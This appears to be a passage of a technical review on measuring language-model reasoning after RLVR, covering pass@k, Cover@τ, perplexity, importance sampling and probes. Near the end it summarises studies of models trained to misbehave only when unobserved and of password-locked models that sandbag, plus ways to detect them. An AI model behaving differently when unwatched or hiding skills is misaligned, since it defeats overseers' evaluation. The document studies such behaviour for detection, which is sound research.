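Researchers can report results for every minimum success probability instead of choosing one. Dragoi and colleagues define Cover@τ, written G(τ), as the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. It is 100% when τ is 0 and can only fall as τ rises. Apart from problems exactly at the threshold, it equals the share of the benchmark in the accessible set for ε = τ.

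Pass@k is a weighted average of this curve. For one problem with success probability p,

∫₀^p k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) dτ = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

which is the problem's pass@k. The integral covers exactly those thresholds that the problem meets. Averaging over all problems gives

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) G(τ) dτ.

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) are the density of a Beta(1, k) distribution, so they integrate to 1. At k = 1, all thresholds have the same weight, and the area under the Cover@τ curve is average accuracy. At k = 1,024, half of the weight is on thresholds below 0.0007 and 95% on thresholds below 0.003. Pass@1,024 therefore depends almost entirely on whether p exceeds a few tenths of a percent, and hardly at all on how far p exceeds that.

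Dragoi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two invented models. One solves every problem with probability 0.5, while the other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With two attempts, the first scores 75% and the second still scores 50%, and the first stays ahead at every larger k. On Cover@τ, however, the first model leads only up to τ = 0.5, where it scores 100%. Above that it scores 0%, while the second model scores 50% at every positive threshold.

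If one model has the higher Cover@τ at every threshold, it also has the higher pass@k at every k, because all the weights are positive. So if two models' pass@k curves cross, their Cover@τ curves must cross too. The example shows that the Cover@τ curves can also cross when the pass@k curves don't.

The values of pass@k for every k would determine the distribution of success probabilities, and therefore the Cover@τ curve. But Cover@τ directly shows the share of problems with p above 0.8, which readers can't see from a plot of pass@k.

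Cover@τ is harder to estimate than pass@k. For a single problem, it jumps from 0 to 1 when p, the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt, reaches τ. The expected value of any estimator based on a fixed number of samples is a polynomial in p, and no polynomial jumps this way, so no unbiased estimator exists. The usual estimate counts the problems for which c/n, the fraction of sampled answers that are correct, is at least τ. With 1,024 samples and τ = 0.2, it mainly misclassifies problems with p within two or three percentage points of the threshold. A threshold of 0.001 would require many more samples.

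### Results on OMEGA

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of OMEGA problems with several RLVR algorithms, then tested the models on problems that differed systematically from the training problems. The table gives averages over the five tasks, in percent. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that adjusts the probability of each output as a whole instead of token by token, and KL-Cov adds a penalty that keeps outputs from becoming too uniform.

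| Model | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| GSPO | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

The model trained with GRPO solves about 1.5 times as many problems as the starting model when it must succeed at least 20% of the time (τ = 0.2), and 11 times as many when it must succeed at least 80% of the time (τ = 0.8). The starting model meets the 80% threshold on only about one in 14 of the problems where it meets the 20% threshold, while the GRPO model does so on just over half of the problems where it meets the 20% threshold. GRPO and GSPO have almost the same average accuracy, but GRPO does better at the 20% threshold and GSPO does better at the 80% threshold.

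The results also depend on the task. A reward for improbable correct proofs had improved coverage of Lean theorems at large k in work by He and colleagues. Dragoi and colleagues used this kind of reward to train a model on algebra problems. Tested on integration, the trained model scored below the starting model at both thresholds (51.7% against 55.7%, and 34.0% against 39.7%). On OMEGA, it scored well above the starting model. Dragoi and colleagues report no margin of error for any of these scores.

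### Majority voting, G-Pass@k and pass^k

Several other measures, including majority voting, also require more than one success. Dragoi and colleagues equate majority voting with Cover@0.5 when the correct answer needs more than half of the votes. This is only approximately true with few samples, because a problem the model solves with probability p = 0.45 will sometimes get a correct majority by luck. If the most common answer wins even without a majority, the threshold isn't fixed, because the result also depends on how the wrong answers are spread.

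Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed G-Pass@k, the chance that at least a share τ of k attempts are correct. From n samples with c correct ones, they estimate it by adding up

C(c, j) C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k)

for every number of successes j from τk, rounded up, to k. When τ is close to zero, one success is enough and the measure equals pass@k. When τ is 1, every attempt has to succeed. That special case is called pass^k, and for one problem it equals p^k.

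The table applies these measures to the two invented models, in percent.

| Measure | Solves every problem half the time | Always solves half the problems |
|---|---|---|
| pass@16 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| G-Pass@16, τ = 0.5 | 59.8 | 50.0 |
| G-Pass@16, τ = 0.75 | 3.8 | 50.0 |
| pass^16 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

As k grows, G-Pass@k approaches Cover@τ for every problem whose success probability isn't exactly τ. The main difference is that G-Pass@k describes what would happen in k attempts, while Cover@τ describes the underlying success probabilities.

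Liu and colleagues tested models from late 2024 and early 2025 and found large gaps between the share of problems a model solved at least once in 16 attempts and the share it solved every time. On problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, QwQ-32B-Preview had a pass@16 of 88.4% but scored only 11.7% when all 16 attempts had to succeed. The single-attempt scores imply that this set had only 11 problems. On the full benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 was much more consistent, scoring 83.6% when half of the 16 attempts had to be correct and 69.5% when all of them did.

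As k grows, pass@k approaches 1 for every model on every problem, and pass^k has the opposite flaw of approaching 0. Pass^k falls because the softmax gives wrong outputs a positive probability too, which keeps p below 1. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time has a pass^20 of 12%. Like pass@k, pass^k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, but its weights, kτ^(k − 1), favour high thresholds.

In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison on business tasks, fine-tuning made no clear difference to pass@5 or pass@20, but the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose. They recommend reporting average accuracy, coverage (pass@k) and repeated success (pass^k) together, since each measures something different.

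### Latent skill and the choice of threshold

Results at high thresholds do little to settle the RLVR dispute. Both sides already accept that RLVR makes models more reliable, and a higher Cover@0.8 after training only confirms this.

If a problem counts only when the model solves it at least 80% of the time, a skill the model seldom shows can never count. Even a threshold of τ = 0.2 excludes most of the successes in dispute. On one OMEGA task, the starting model led clearly only at thresholds below 0.01. Dragoi and colleagues call their measure a "reliability-controlled reasoning boundary", which is accurate as long as readers don't take it for the limit of what the model can ever do.

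One way around this is to set τ just above the chance rate. This removes successes that blind guessing could explain and keeps other rare successes. Schumann and Riezler's test for multiple-choice questions works similarly. Because the chance rate varies between problems, each problem needs its own threshold. The threshold might be 0.05 for a problem with 30 possible answers and close to zero for a formal proof.

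On AIME, however, this rule fails for a model that solves a problem with sound reasoning once in 1,000 attempts. A uniform guess among the 1,000 possible answers succeeds equally often, so only the written solutions, not success rates, can distinguish the two. Even a model that succeeds twice as often as chance is hard to identify, because a standard test needs about 9,000 samples of one problem to distinguish a success rate of 0.002 from one of 0.001 about 80% of the time.

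A success rate above chance shows that the model is doing something other than blind guessing. It may be using a partial method, a remembered answer or a skill that it rarely uses successfully. Beating chance doesn't settle whether a rare skill counts as an ability, because that depends on what someone wants to know.

### When rare success is useful

With a reliable verifier, a success rate of one in 1,000 can be useful. A user who runs the model until an output passes needs 1,000 attempts on average, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance of success. That many attempts may be worthwhile for a theorem nobody has proved, because Lean can reject the failed proofs without human help. A single success can also matter for harmful requests. If someone can repeat a request until the model complies, a low threshold is the right one for measuring the risk.

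When a model rarely succeeds, the verifier must almost never accept an incorrect output. If a model is correct about once in 1,000 attempts and the verifier accepts one in 1,000 incorrect outputs, about half of the accepted outputs will be wrong. For 90% of them to be right, the verifier can accept only about one in 9,000 incorrect outputs. Unit tests with gaps or a language model acting as judge may not meet that standard.

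The verifier also determines how much RLVR changes in practice. Suppose training raises p from 0.001 to 0.5. With a perfect verifier, a user can get a solution from either model, but training cuts the number of attempts needed from 1,000 to two on average. Without one, a user of the original model has no good way to pick out the one correct output in 1,000, while the trained model gives a correct answer half the time.

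## Scoring solutions by their probability

Sampling can't distinguish a model that solves a problem once in a billion attempts from one that never solves it. Researchers can instead give the model a finished solution from another source and compute how likely the model was to write it. This takes little compute, because one pass over the text gives the probability of every token in it.

For a problem x and a solution y with tokens y₁ to y_T, the sequence log-probability is

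log P(y | x) = Σ log P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t − 1)),

added up over all T tokens. Longer texts have lower totals, so researchers usually report perplexity, which averages over the length:

perplexity = exp(−log P(y | x) / T).

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 1.2 means it typically gave each token a probability of 1/1.2, or 83%. Perplexity can be computed even for a solution the model never produced in 1,024 attempts, so it seems to detect skills that are too rare to show up in sampling.

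### Perplexity before and after RLVR

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues picked two AIME24 problems at random and had Qwen2.5-7B and its RL-trained version each generate 16 responses per problem. They then measured the responses' perplexity under the base model, and the RL-trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range of the base model's own. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already produce this reasoning.

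Two problems are a small sample, but *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) found a similar pattern on MATH500. Responses from a GRPO-trained model clustered where its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, assigned the highest average log-probability per token. RLVR therefore seems to move these models towards text to which the base model already assigns high probability.

Wu and colleagues used both ProRL and its starting model to score solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They grouped the problems by whether ProRL had lost them, gained them or left them unsolved. On the lost AIME24 problems, the perplexity of Claude's solutions rose from 1.70 under the starting model to 2.12 under ProRL. The table gives the results for olympiad problems, the only benchmark with figures for all three groups.

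| Problems | R1's solutions, before RLVR | R1's solutions, after RLVR | Claude's solutions, before RLVR | Claude's solutions, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.51 | 1.83 |
| Gained | 1.41 | 1.28 | 1.65 | 1.38 |
| Unsolved by both | 1.62 | 1.94 | 5.98 | 9.55 |

Perplexity fell only on the gained problems, which suggests that it partly reflects ability. But it also rose on problems that neither model solved, where there was no observed loss of ability. ProRL may assign lower probability to other models' writing in general. Scores for problems that both models solved would help to test this, but the table omits them. The gained row may also cover only three problems, the number that ProRL-1.5B-v1 gained on this benchmark in the main comparison.

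Familiarity with a writing style affects the scores too. ProRL's starting model had trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. On the unsolved AIME24 problems, it gave R1's solutions a perplexity of 1.82 and Claude's a perplexity of 8.76. The problems were the same, so the gap must come from the texts. Perplexity also doesn't separate solved problems from unsolved ones across benchmarks. For Claude's solutions, perplexity was 1.70 on AIME24 problems that the starting model had solved and 1.65 on olympiad problems that it had failed on every attempt.

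### One solution out of a vast number

A long solution is improbable even when its perplexity is low. At a perplexity of 1.2, a 1,000-token solution has a probability of 1.2^(−1,000), or about 10^(−79). The two correct solutions that Yue and colleagues print from Qwen2.5-7B are 1,058 and 967 tokens long. At the same perplexity, their probabilities would be about 10^(−84) and 10^(−77), yet both appeared within 2,048 samples. The success probability p is the sum of the probabilities of all correct solutions, so scoring one solution gives only a lower bound on p. For the 1,000-token solution, that bound is about 10^(−79), which is too low to show whether the model can solve the problem.

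The rest of the sum can be large or negligible. Suppose the 1,000-token solution has 256 places where the model is equally likely to use either of two interchangeable wordings. The solution then has 2^256, or about 10^77, versions with a combined probability of about 0.8%, so the model would solve the problem about once in 130 attempts. Now suppose a solution to a second problem has the same length and the same perplexity of 1.2, but only 128 such places. The combined probability of its versions is about 10^(−41), so the model would effectively never solve this problem unless it had some other solution. A researcher who scored only one version of each solution would get the same probability for both.

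Averaging over length is also a problem when RLVR changes how much a model writes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 3,248 tokens per response on AIME problems, while its RL-trained version averaged 6,504. If responses of these two lengths both had a perplexity of 1.2 under the base model, the longer one would be about 10^258 times less probable. It would need a perplexity of about 1.1 to be equally probable. Low perplexity therefore doesn't support Yue and colleagues' statement that the RL-trained model's responses are "highly likely to be generated by the base model".

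### Tokens that decide the outcome

A solution can depend on one unlikely step, such as introducing the right substitution. If a model gives every token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 90%, the perplexity is 1.11. If it instead gives one of those tokens a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises only to 1.13, although the model will almost never take that step.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much a small share of tokens affects accuracy. They let Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but inserted the RL-trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, which happened at about 4% of positions. Average accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL-trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual first word, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%.

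Most of the inserted tokens were ordinary changes of wording, so many of that 4% probably made little difference. Each insertion also changed the text that the base model continued from. The experiment shows that a few choices can redirect a whole solution, but it doesn't identify which ones.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) defines a quantity that would identify decisive tokens. It is the change in the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer when the model adds one token. To measure it, a researcher can sample many continuations from just before and just after the token. If 1% of the continuations succeed before it and 60% after it, the token is decisive, whatever its effect on perplexity. This still requires sampling, but far less than waiting for the model to produce the token on its own.

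### Probable solutions that are wrong

A model can give a wrong solution a higher probability than any correct one. For example, a model might have only three possible responses to a problem: a wrong one with probability 0.4 and two correct ones with probability 0.3 each. The wrong response scores highest, but a sampled response is correct 60% of the time.

The perplexity tests don't compare right and wrong solutions to the same problem, but experiments with power sampling provide indirect evidence of how their probabilities compare. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete response to a power α and rescales the results, which favors responses that were already probable. Karan and Du use α = 4 and approximate the method by repeatedly rewriting parts of a response, using the base model's probabilities to decide whether to keep each change. In the three-response example, power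 sampling with α = 4 would reduce accuracy from 60% to 39%.

The table compares their main result with tests by Zhang and colleagues on another model. It gives accuracy in percent.

| Base model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH500 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
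| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |

In the first row, power sampling nearly matches RLVR, and Karan and Du take this as evidence that base models reason much better than ordinary sampling shows. But much of the gain comes from reducing randomness, since low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0%. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for their ordinary samples, so power sampling had less room to improve on them.

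On AIME, favoring probable responses brought no consistent improvement. It scored 13.8% on AIME 2025, about the same as the 13.3% from always taking the most likely token. The sampler is only approximate and responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, so a better version might do more. Even so, high probability under the base model is not the same as correctness. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and repetitive text is highly probable because the model can predict the next repetition almost perfectly once a phrase has appeared several times.

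### Importance sampling with the RL-trained model

The base model's success probability can be estimated without waiting for the base model to succeed. Importance sampling draws solutions from a model that succeeds more often, called the proposal, and weights each one to correct for the difference. An RL-trained model is a natural proposal. With n of its samples, the estimate of the base model's p is

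(1/n) Σ R(yᵢ) × P_base(yᵢ | x) / P_RL(yᵢ | x),

where R is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. If half of the RL-trained model's samples are correct and their average weight is 0.00002, the estimate is p = 0.00001. Direct sampling would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of even one success.

The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every correct solution that the base model can. Truncating the RL-trained model's output with top-p sampling breaks this condition. Both probabilities must also be computed under the sampling settings in question.

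The main difficulty is that the weights vary widely. Each weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the models accumulate. As a rough model, suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 1,000 tokens, the log-weight then has a variance of 10. If it is normally distributed, the mean squared weight is e^10, or about 22,000, times the square of the mean weight. It would therefore take about 22,000 correct solutions just to bring the standard error down to the size of the estimate. For 6,504 tokens, it would take about 10^28.

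With fewer samples, the estimate is usually too low, because a few very large weights make up most of the average and a small sample tends to miss them. In the 1,000-token example, the median weight is about 1/150 of the average. The estimate is also usually too low if the base model's correct solutions mostly use a method that the RL-trained model now almost never uses. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that the base model can't solve the problem.

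If half of the samples come from the base model and half from the RL-trained one, and the denominator is the average of the two models' probabilities, no weight can exceed 2. The estimate then needs at most about twice as many samples as direct sampling for the same accuracy, and it may need far fewer. How much this method helps depends on how similar the two models' correct solutions are.

Probability ratios can also make the claim that the base model already contains the RL-trained model's reasoning more precise. Suppose no response is more than M times as probable under the RL-trained model as under the base model. Then M × ln(1/δ) base samples are enough to obtain a draw from the RL-trained model's distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a standard result on rejection sampling, which *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) uses in its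 proofs. For M = 1,000 and 95% probability, about 3,000 samples are enough. Perplexity gives no such guarantee. For long responses, however, M can be extremely large, for the same reason that the weights vary so much.

### Estimating a solution in stages

The probability p of a rare success is easier to estimate if the solution can be split into stages that each succeed more often. For a solution with five stages, p is the chance of completing the first, times the chance of completing the second given the first, and so on. If each chance is 10%, p is 0.00001. Estimating each chance from 1,000 samples gives an estimate of p with a relative standard error of about 21%. If those 5,000 samples were instead attempts at the whole solution, there would be only a 5% chance that any of them succeeded.

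This staged method works only if a verifier can recognize when the model has completed a stage and every correct solution passes through the stages. Each stage must also start from a varied set of partial solutions that the base model wrote. If every attempt starts from an expert's partial solution, that text may already contain the key idea, and the result is then weak evidence of whether the model would have found it.

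Theoretical papers often assume the chance of success at each step instead of measuring it. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) assumes that from any correct partial solution, the model continues correctly with probability at least γ. The chance of completing L steps is then at least γ^L. For γ = 0.5 and 30 steps, this lower bound is about one in a billion. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) derives a similar exponential decline for problems with only one correct chain of steps. Whether sampling can reveal a skill depends heavily on the length of the solution and the success rate per step, and both have to be measured for the model in question.

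No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used an RL-trained model as a proposal to estimate how often its base model solves a reasoning problem. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) comes closest. It combines stages with importance weights and estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer from a partial solution, using a smaller model to write the continuations. It uses these estimates to rank partial solutions for training, so only their order matters. On AIME24 and GPQA, where the small model was much weaker, the base model had to write the continuations itself. A good proposal would be most useful on hard problems like these.

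### Methods for rare outputs

Research on rare failures has tested such estimators against known probabilities, though on much simpler tasks. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used transformers with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be each model's most likely next token on random text. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, but each estimation method could run it only about 65,000 times.

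Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the target token. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs. One of these split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different inputs, turning 65,000 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was the most accurate overall, followed by the recombination method. The simplest extrapolation did barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

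Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returns zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which wouldn't be available in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a method that keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this in stages with stricter thresholds. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass each threshold. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, this method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. The recombination method tended to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates carried a much larger penalty.

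These results don't transfer directly to reasoning. The models always chose their most likely token, so all the randomness came from the input, and the target was one token rather than any of a vast number of correct solutions. Wu and Hilton suggest long generated outputs as future work. An estimator for reasoning could still be checked against ordinary sampling. On problems that a base model solves about 1% of the time, 10,000 ordinary samples measure p with a relative error of about 10%. An estimator that matched those values with a few hundred samples would be worth trying on problems that the base model has never solved.

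## Evidence from internal states and further training

Pass@k and estimates of rare success both concern how likely a model is to write a correct solution. If rare successes are signs of a skill, the model should show other signs of it too. Researchers have looked for these in models' internal activations, how fast models learn from a few examples, and how much models gain from RLVR.

### Facts that a model ranks first but never gives

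Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether an answer is correct. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used probes to test whether three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters encode facts that they don't express. They used about 1,700 questions for each model, such as who wrote a given book or which company makes a given product.

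For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and define the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from a probe or from the model's output probabilities. They call knowledge hidden if the probe ranks the answers better than every score based on output probabilities.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. The two correct and four wrong candidate answers formed eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put the correct answer first in three pairs. Ranking them by asking the model whether each was correct did so in five pairs, and ranking them with the probe did so in all eight.

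The candidates came from 1,000 samples per question, plus the reference answer if the model never gave it. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model answered correctly when it always took the most likely token. They paired each of these answers with a wrong one sampled at high temperature and trained the probe to tell the two apart. Because both answers belong to a question the model can answer, the probe can't succeed just by detecting which questions are easy for the model.

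The probes' ranking scores were on average 40% higher than those of the best output-based method (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong, yet the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate. The table compares this with coverage, in percent of questions.

| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when always taking the most likely token | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
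| Probe's first choice among the samples is correct | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| The same, with the reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |
| At least one of 1,000 samples is correct | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 |

Coverage and the probe disagree in both directions. Coverage misses facts that the model never states, and it counts many questions for which the probe ranks a wrong answer above the correct one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the correct samples for these questions were guesses. The two measures also rank the models differently. Gemma has the highest coverage but the lowest score in the third row, though with only three models, that could also mean that Gemma's probe was worse.

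### What the probe may have learned

The probe could have learned to favor probable text instead of correct answers, because the correct examples it was trained on were the model's preferred answers. But this can't explain the 9%, because a probe that favored probable text would rank an answer the model never gives near the bottom.

A more serious concern is that the probe may have learned to recognize the wording of reference answers. The correct training examples matched the reference answers exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled freely and could be oddly phrased. Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with the model's probabilities, but not with a classifier given only the text of the answer.

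Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) made that comparison in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, using experiments where models wrote their own answers. A classifier using ten surface features of the answer matched or beat the probes when tested on new tasks. In a more controlled experiment, they asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe gave a valid conclusion a higher score than an invalid one 96% of the time, so the hidden states contained information about validity.

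Most of that information was also in the output. The difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 89% of the time, but the model always favored "YES". Moving the decision threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the hidden states. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe was less than one percentage point better than the output scores.

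*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* found that probes trained on one task often fail on another, so a probe's success on facts is weak evidence about mathematics. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested both subjects with probes that were given only the question and predicted whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's hidden states usually did about as well as probes on the model's own, partly because the models tended to succeed on the same questions. On questions where two models differed, probes on a model's own states did about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics. So far, probes offer little independent evidence about the mathematical successes at issue in the RLVR dispute.

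### Recognizing an answer and producing it

Recognizing a correct answer can also be much easier than finding it. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding the factors of 8,633 takes a search. Similarly, a model that ranks a valid proof above invalid ones may still be unable to write one. Recalling a fact such as an author's name requires little working out, so if a model ranks the right name above hundreds of plausible ones, and wording doesn't explain the ranking, that is good evidence that the model has stored the fact.

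*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) proposes a test closer to producing an answer. It gives the model only the first token of the correct answer and lets the model write the rest. As a control, it supplies the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type and similar probability. If the model completes the right answer but doesn't turn the wrong cues into equally convincing answers, the correct cue probably helped it recall a stored fact. The equivalent in mathematics would be to supply the first step of a solution, but that step may contain the idea the model lacked.

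### Learning from a few examples

If a model performs a task well after training on a few examples, it probably had most of the skill already, because so few examples can't contain much of it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, express this idea in bits. If a model gives the correct label a probability of P, encoding that label costs −log₂ P bits. For n training examples, the excess description length is

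Σ (cost of label i just before training on it) − n × (average cost of a new label after training).

Suppose two models each need 5 bits to encode a label at first and 1 bit after 1,000 examples. If the first model reaches 1 bit after ten examples, its total excess above 1 bit per label is 40 bits. If the second model improves steadily over all 1,000, its excess is about 2,000 bits. Both reach the same final performance, but the second had to learn about 50 times as much information.

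One example can have a large effect if it shows the model which of several known rules to use, such as whether to answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or "a simple addition problem". Donoway and colleagues warn that learning the answer format also causes rapid early improvement, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap it measures.

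Fast learning is weak evidence without a control, because some tasks are easy for any model to learn. A suitable control is a similar model that is known to lack the skill and is given the same training. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made this comparison for unwanted behaviors. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave, for example by leaving out obvious risks, only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the output. Each had a matched control without the hidden behavior. Using ten prompting attacks, the researchers couldn't tell the models from their controls.

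They then trained all ten models on 450 open examples of the behavior, updating only a small share of the trainable parameters. When 5% were updated, each model with a hidden behavior learned to show it openly faster than its control. With too few, neither learned it, and with too many, the control caught up. A positive result therefore depends on limiting the share of parameters updated, and the right limit varies by behavior. Updating 3% to 10% usually worked best for four of the behaviors, but the fifth, leaving tasks unfinished, needed 10% to 50%.

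These experiments concern behaviors that the control could also perform but rarely did. Password-locked models test skills more directly. Developers train these models to solve problems well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise, so the skill is known to be present. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that an intervention during text generation recovered the hidden skill about as well as fine-tuning did in eleven such models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It still describes fine-tuning as the most reliable method that changes the weights.

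Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that one good demonstration often restored most of the performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one group of problems also unlocked performance on others, which is hard to explain by memorization. But on a task that involved explaining errors in code, training on reference explanations never restored the full skill, so slow or incomplete learning doesn't prove that a skill is absent.

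A password-locked model uses its skill reliably once the password is present, so training only has to remove the need for the password. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts may instead make a mistake somewhere in almost every solution, and a few demonstrations may not fix that. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can also add something new, because they may contain behavior that the model would not have produced by itself.

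To apply the test to pass@k, researchers could take problems that a base model solves a few times in 1,024 attempts and problems that it never solves, matched for topic and solution length. If rare successes reflect a latent skill, brief training on separate problems should improve the model more on the first group than on the second. Some of that difference would be expected anyway, because the first group starts with higher success rates. As a control, researchers could give the same training to a second base model that occasionally solves the second group but never the first.

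### Does pass@k predict the gains from RLVR?

*The Flexibility Trap* used pass@k to predict which token generation order would suit RL best. Its models can generate tokens in any order, but they had higher pass@k at large k when restricted to left-to-right order. The paper therefore used that order for RL, and the trained model scored 89.1% on GSM8K, which compares well with methods that keep the free order. The prediction succeeded, but left-to-right training also avoids approximations that the other methods need, and this alone could explain the result.

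To test the prediction, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved many checkpoints along the way and trained them with GRPO. Checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards, on both GSM8K and MATH, for k up to 32.

However, longer pretraining improves many things at once, so pass@k may just have tracked how far pretraining had progressed. A model's final score also includes its starting score. If RL added 10 points to every copy, the scores before and after would correlate perfectly, even though copies with higher starting scores gained no more than the others.

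Two of their other results show that the starting score can be a poor guide to the gain from RL. A 4-billion-parameter model started with higher scores on MATH than the smaller model but didn't gain more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gains. For some early copies, RL worked with one random seed and failed with another. Both runs started from the same weights, so they had the same starting pass@k, and it couldn't have predicted which one would fail.

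*What Will Post-Training Fix?* examines gains on individual problems for two starting models, using the problems that each model solved at least once but in less than about 10% of 256 attempts. The table gives its correlations between several measures available before training and the average gain in success rate across eight or ten training runs, mostly RL.

| Measure before training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
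|---|---|---|
| The starting model's success rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| A larger related model's success rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Highest correlation that noise allows | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The starting model's success rate accounts for only about 4% and 10% of the variation that a perfect predictor could explain. Separate training runs largely improve on the same problems, so randomness in training isn't the main reason the success rate explains so little. The gains of one existing trained model predict those of a new run better than any measure available before training. The overlap between runs also holds for 2025 and 2026 competition problems, so it doesn't depend on older problems that the models may have memorized.

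The correlations would probably be higher if the study had included problems that the starting models never solved or often solved. Every success rate in the narrow range it did include gives a pass@1,024 of at least 98%, so pass@1,024 is nearly the same for all of these problems, even though some improve far more than others.

A low pass@k doesn't rule out large gains from further training. In *AuXSpec*, the RL-trained model solved 88.2% of problems within eight attempts, while its starting model solved 85.7% within 256. The paper also cites a report that prolonged RL produces the largest gains where the starting model is weak.

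In theory, a model's pass@k should have some connection to how much it gains from further training, because training that rewards only final answers needs correct answers to reinforce. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, improving much on the base model with such rewards can take exponentially many checks of sampled answers. This worst-case result doesn't predict how much a particular model will gain on a particular problem.

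### Changed versions of the same problem

Researchers can also change the numbers in a problem, as in the Aimeville example, and check whether the model's rare successes carry over. This test would need only ordinary sampling rather than further training, but it doesn't seem to have been combined with pass@k at large k.

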